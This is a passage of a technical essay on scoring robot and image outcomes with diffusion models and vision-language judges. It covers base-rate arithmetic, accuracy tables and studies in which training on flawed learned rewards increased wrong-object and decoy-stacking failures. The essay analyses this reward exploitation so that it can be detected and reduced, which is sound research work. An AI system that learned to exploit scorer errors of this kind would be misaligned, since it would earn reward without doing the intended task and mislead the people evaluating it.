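For 90% of the accepted scenes to be correct, the scorer could accept at most about 8 of the 900 wrong scenes while still accepting 70 correct ones. Under the same assumption, that requires a pairwise accuracy of about 98%.

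A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but also rejects more correct scenes. *VLAW* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model used to judge whether a robot succeeded, too often counted failures as successes when it gave plain yes-or-no answers. In a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts, counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false successes.

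A wrongly accepted scene usually does more harm than a wrongly rejected one. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of error in simulated games and navigation tasks. Agents that received false rewards ended with lower scores than agents that missed some deserved ones. Missing a reward slows learning, but a false reward leads the agent into a mistake that it must undo before it can make progress. The researchers based the rewards on the similarity between a CLIP-type model's vectors, which stayed high when they reversed the agent's actions, swapped the order of two subtasks or left one out.

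### Why training increases the accepted mistakes

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, makes attempts more frequent when they receive a higher reward than the alternatives. It has no other information about whether an attempt was correct. Early in training, most attempts fail in simple ways, such as the robot dropping the block. A reversed stack then receives a higher reward than most attempts, so training makes it more frequent.

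Suppose 10% of the first attempts end in a correct stack, 10% in a reversed stack and 80% in no stack at all. The score accepts 70%, 40% and 5% of them, and training makes each accepted attempt 11 times as likely relative to each rejected one. The new share of an outcome is proportional to its old share multiplied by (11 × accepted + 1 × rejected):

| Outcome | Share before | Accepted | Relative weight | Share after |
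|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stack | 10% | 70% | 0.8 | 32% |
| Reversed stack | 10% | 40% | 0.5 | 20% |
| No stack | 80% | 5% | 1.2 | 48% |

The success rate has more than tripled, but reversed stacks have also doubled. Both outcomes received more than the average reward of 0.15 across all attempts.

This calculation assumes that the score accepts 40% of reversed stacks at random. A real score probably accepts the ones that share some feature, such as a bare table or blocks close to the camera. A robot that learns to produce this feature every time can have nearly all its reversed stacks accepted, and could get more reward from them than from correct ones.

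Luo, Xu and colleagues found that training on Robometer's score raised the drawer robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-object failures by 10.9. When they trained it on the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. Wrong-object failures also rose on a physical robot arm, from 8.3% to 24.2%, after training on Robometer's score.

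Their other task resembles the block problem. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. In one layout, Robometer scored stacks with the decoy 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. After training, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts, up from 20%. In two other layouts, correct stacks scored higher on average, and after training the robot no longer stacked the decoy.

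The predicted reward can also keep rising while a robot never completes its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes this happening in a simulated nut-assembly task, where the robot was trained only on a vision-language model's reward.

These results suggest adding average scores to the test. Luo, Xu and colleagues use the robot's early attempts to compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, training should make them more frequent. The choice of comparison depends on the robot. If it picks the first block by position, a reversed stack mainly replaces a correct one, so correct stacks need the higher average. If a reversed stack can replace any attempt, it has to score below the average of all attempts, which is much harder.

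This check predicted the direction of the change in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions only after training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The robot will find new kinds of scenes as it learns, so someone should keep labelling a sample of its attempts during training, without looking at the score.

Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. In simulation, a more effective fix was to return every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, render the video again and score that version. With this reward, the stacking robot's success rate rose from 19% to 82%, and the robot no longer stacked the decoy. The fix wouldn't help with the red and blue blocks, because the goal names both.

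### Asking a vision-language model instead

A vision-language model can judge the same picture by answering a question about it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, use the probability of the answer "yes" as the score:

r(x, c) = P(Yes | x, "Is this a good image of: c?")

They gave each scorer one image with a right and a wrong caption, and measured how often the right caption scored higher. Guessing gives 50%:

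| Scorer | Winoground | What'sUp | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked yes or no | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

ImageReward and HPSv3 are reward models, trained to predict which of two generated images people prefer. HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scores 16.5 points lower than it on Winoground. Su and colleagues blame the training data, which pairs two images with the same prompt. The images often differ in style and quality as well as correctness, so a model can learn to favour the more attractive one. When they added pairs with one image and two different prompts, the model judged arrangements better and predicted people's preferences no worse.

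Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 83.4% on Winoground is the share of single choices it got right, whereas a text score counts an item only if both choices are right. If the two choices were independent, 83.4% would correspond to a text score of about 70%, and CLIP's 55.4% would correspond to 31%, which is the text score Anudeep and Poddar measured for a small CLIP model. Under the same assumption, Stable Diffusion 2.0's text score of 36% would correspond to about 60% of single choices right, which is much closer to CLIP's result than to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

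For a reward, the choice between images matters more than the choice between captions. Anudeep and Poddar report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, gets a text score of 46.75%, an image score of 42.5% and a group score of 30.0% on Winoground. The image score is far above the 10.2% that Krojer and colleagues got from Stable Diffusion's relative score. It is also close to LLaVA's text score, which suggests that the offset between images affects the probability of "yes" less. That would make sense, because the model is asked directly whether the caption fits the picture, not how probable the picture is.

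Newer models do well at judging robot videos, at least in familiar settings. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, compared several of them with RoboJev-27B, an open model that he fine-tuned for this purpose. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures:

| Judge | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
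| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev-27B saw ten frames of each attempt and, where available, the final pictures from other cameras. The general-purpose models saw four frames, so the comparison isn't equal. The extra frames probably matter, because RoboJev-27B's pairwise accuracy in the unfamiliar settings fell from 89.0% to 77.6% when it saw only the final picture. RoboJev-27B takes about a quarter of a second per attempt on a data-centre processor.

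Base rates affect these judges too. If RoboJev-27B accepted failed attempts at the same rate as it rejected successful ones, and 10% of attempts succeeded, 69% of the attempts it accepted would be successes on the familiar robot, but only about 28% in the unfamiliar settings. Chen doesn't report accuracy on wrong arrangements separately, and he hasn't yet trained a robot on the model's judgements.

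Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, did train real robots this way. They made examples of failure by keeping the video of a successful attempt and changing the instruction to one the robot had not fulfilled. With their 8-billion-parameter reward model, the robot's success rate at putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel rose from 5% to 50%. The rate reached only 10% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose robotics model, provided the reward, and 75% when a person did. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

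The changed instructions should have taught the reward model to attend to which object the instruction names, but when Luo, Xu and colleagues trained their drawer robot on it, wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points and successes by 5.9. The reward model had given both outcomes an average score of 0.95. So a vision-language model needs the same test on the robot's own pictures, even if it does well on general benchmarks.

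### What would still favour a diffusion score

In theory, a diffusion model's matching score doesn't depend on the caption's prior probability, so it could have an advantage over a vision-language model for unusual goals. A vision-language model may output "no" for "a mug under a keyboard" partly because that arrangement is rare. This advantage would hardly matter for the blocks.

The denoising score may also suit goals that are hard to judge as simply met or unmet. When Luo, He and colleagues asked people which of two simulated movements looked more natural, 62.5% to 87.5% chose the poses learned with TADPoLe over those learned with a CLIP reward. A reward for kneeling naturally can be useful without a precise definition of success, whereas stacking blocks in a given order has a definite right answer.

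The diffusion score would be more practical as a second check. Suppose a vision-language model accepts 95% of correct scenes and 5% of swapped ones. If 10% of scenes are correct and the rest are swapped, 68% of the accepted scenes are correct. The diffusion score in the base-rate example accepts 70% of correct scenes and 40% of swapped ones. Requiring both scorers to accept a scene raises the 68% to 79% if they make their mistakes independently, but it also lowers the share of correct scenes that earn a reward from 95% to 66.5%.

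It is doubtful that the diffusion score adds independent information to the vision-language model's score, since Krojer and colleagues found no evidence that Stable Diffusion gets items right that other models miss. A stricter threshold for the vision-language model might achieve as much with less computation. Running both scorers on the same labelled pictures would show whether the diffusion score is worth using. It would be if it ranked correct scenes above swapped ones more often than the vision-language model did, or if it rejected swapped scenes that the vision-language model accepted even at a stricter threshold.
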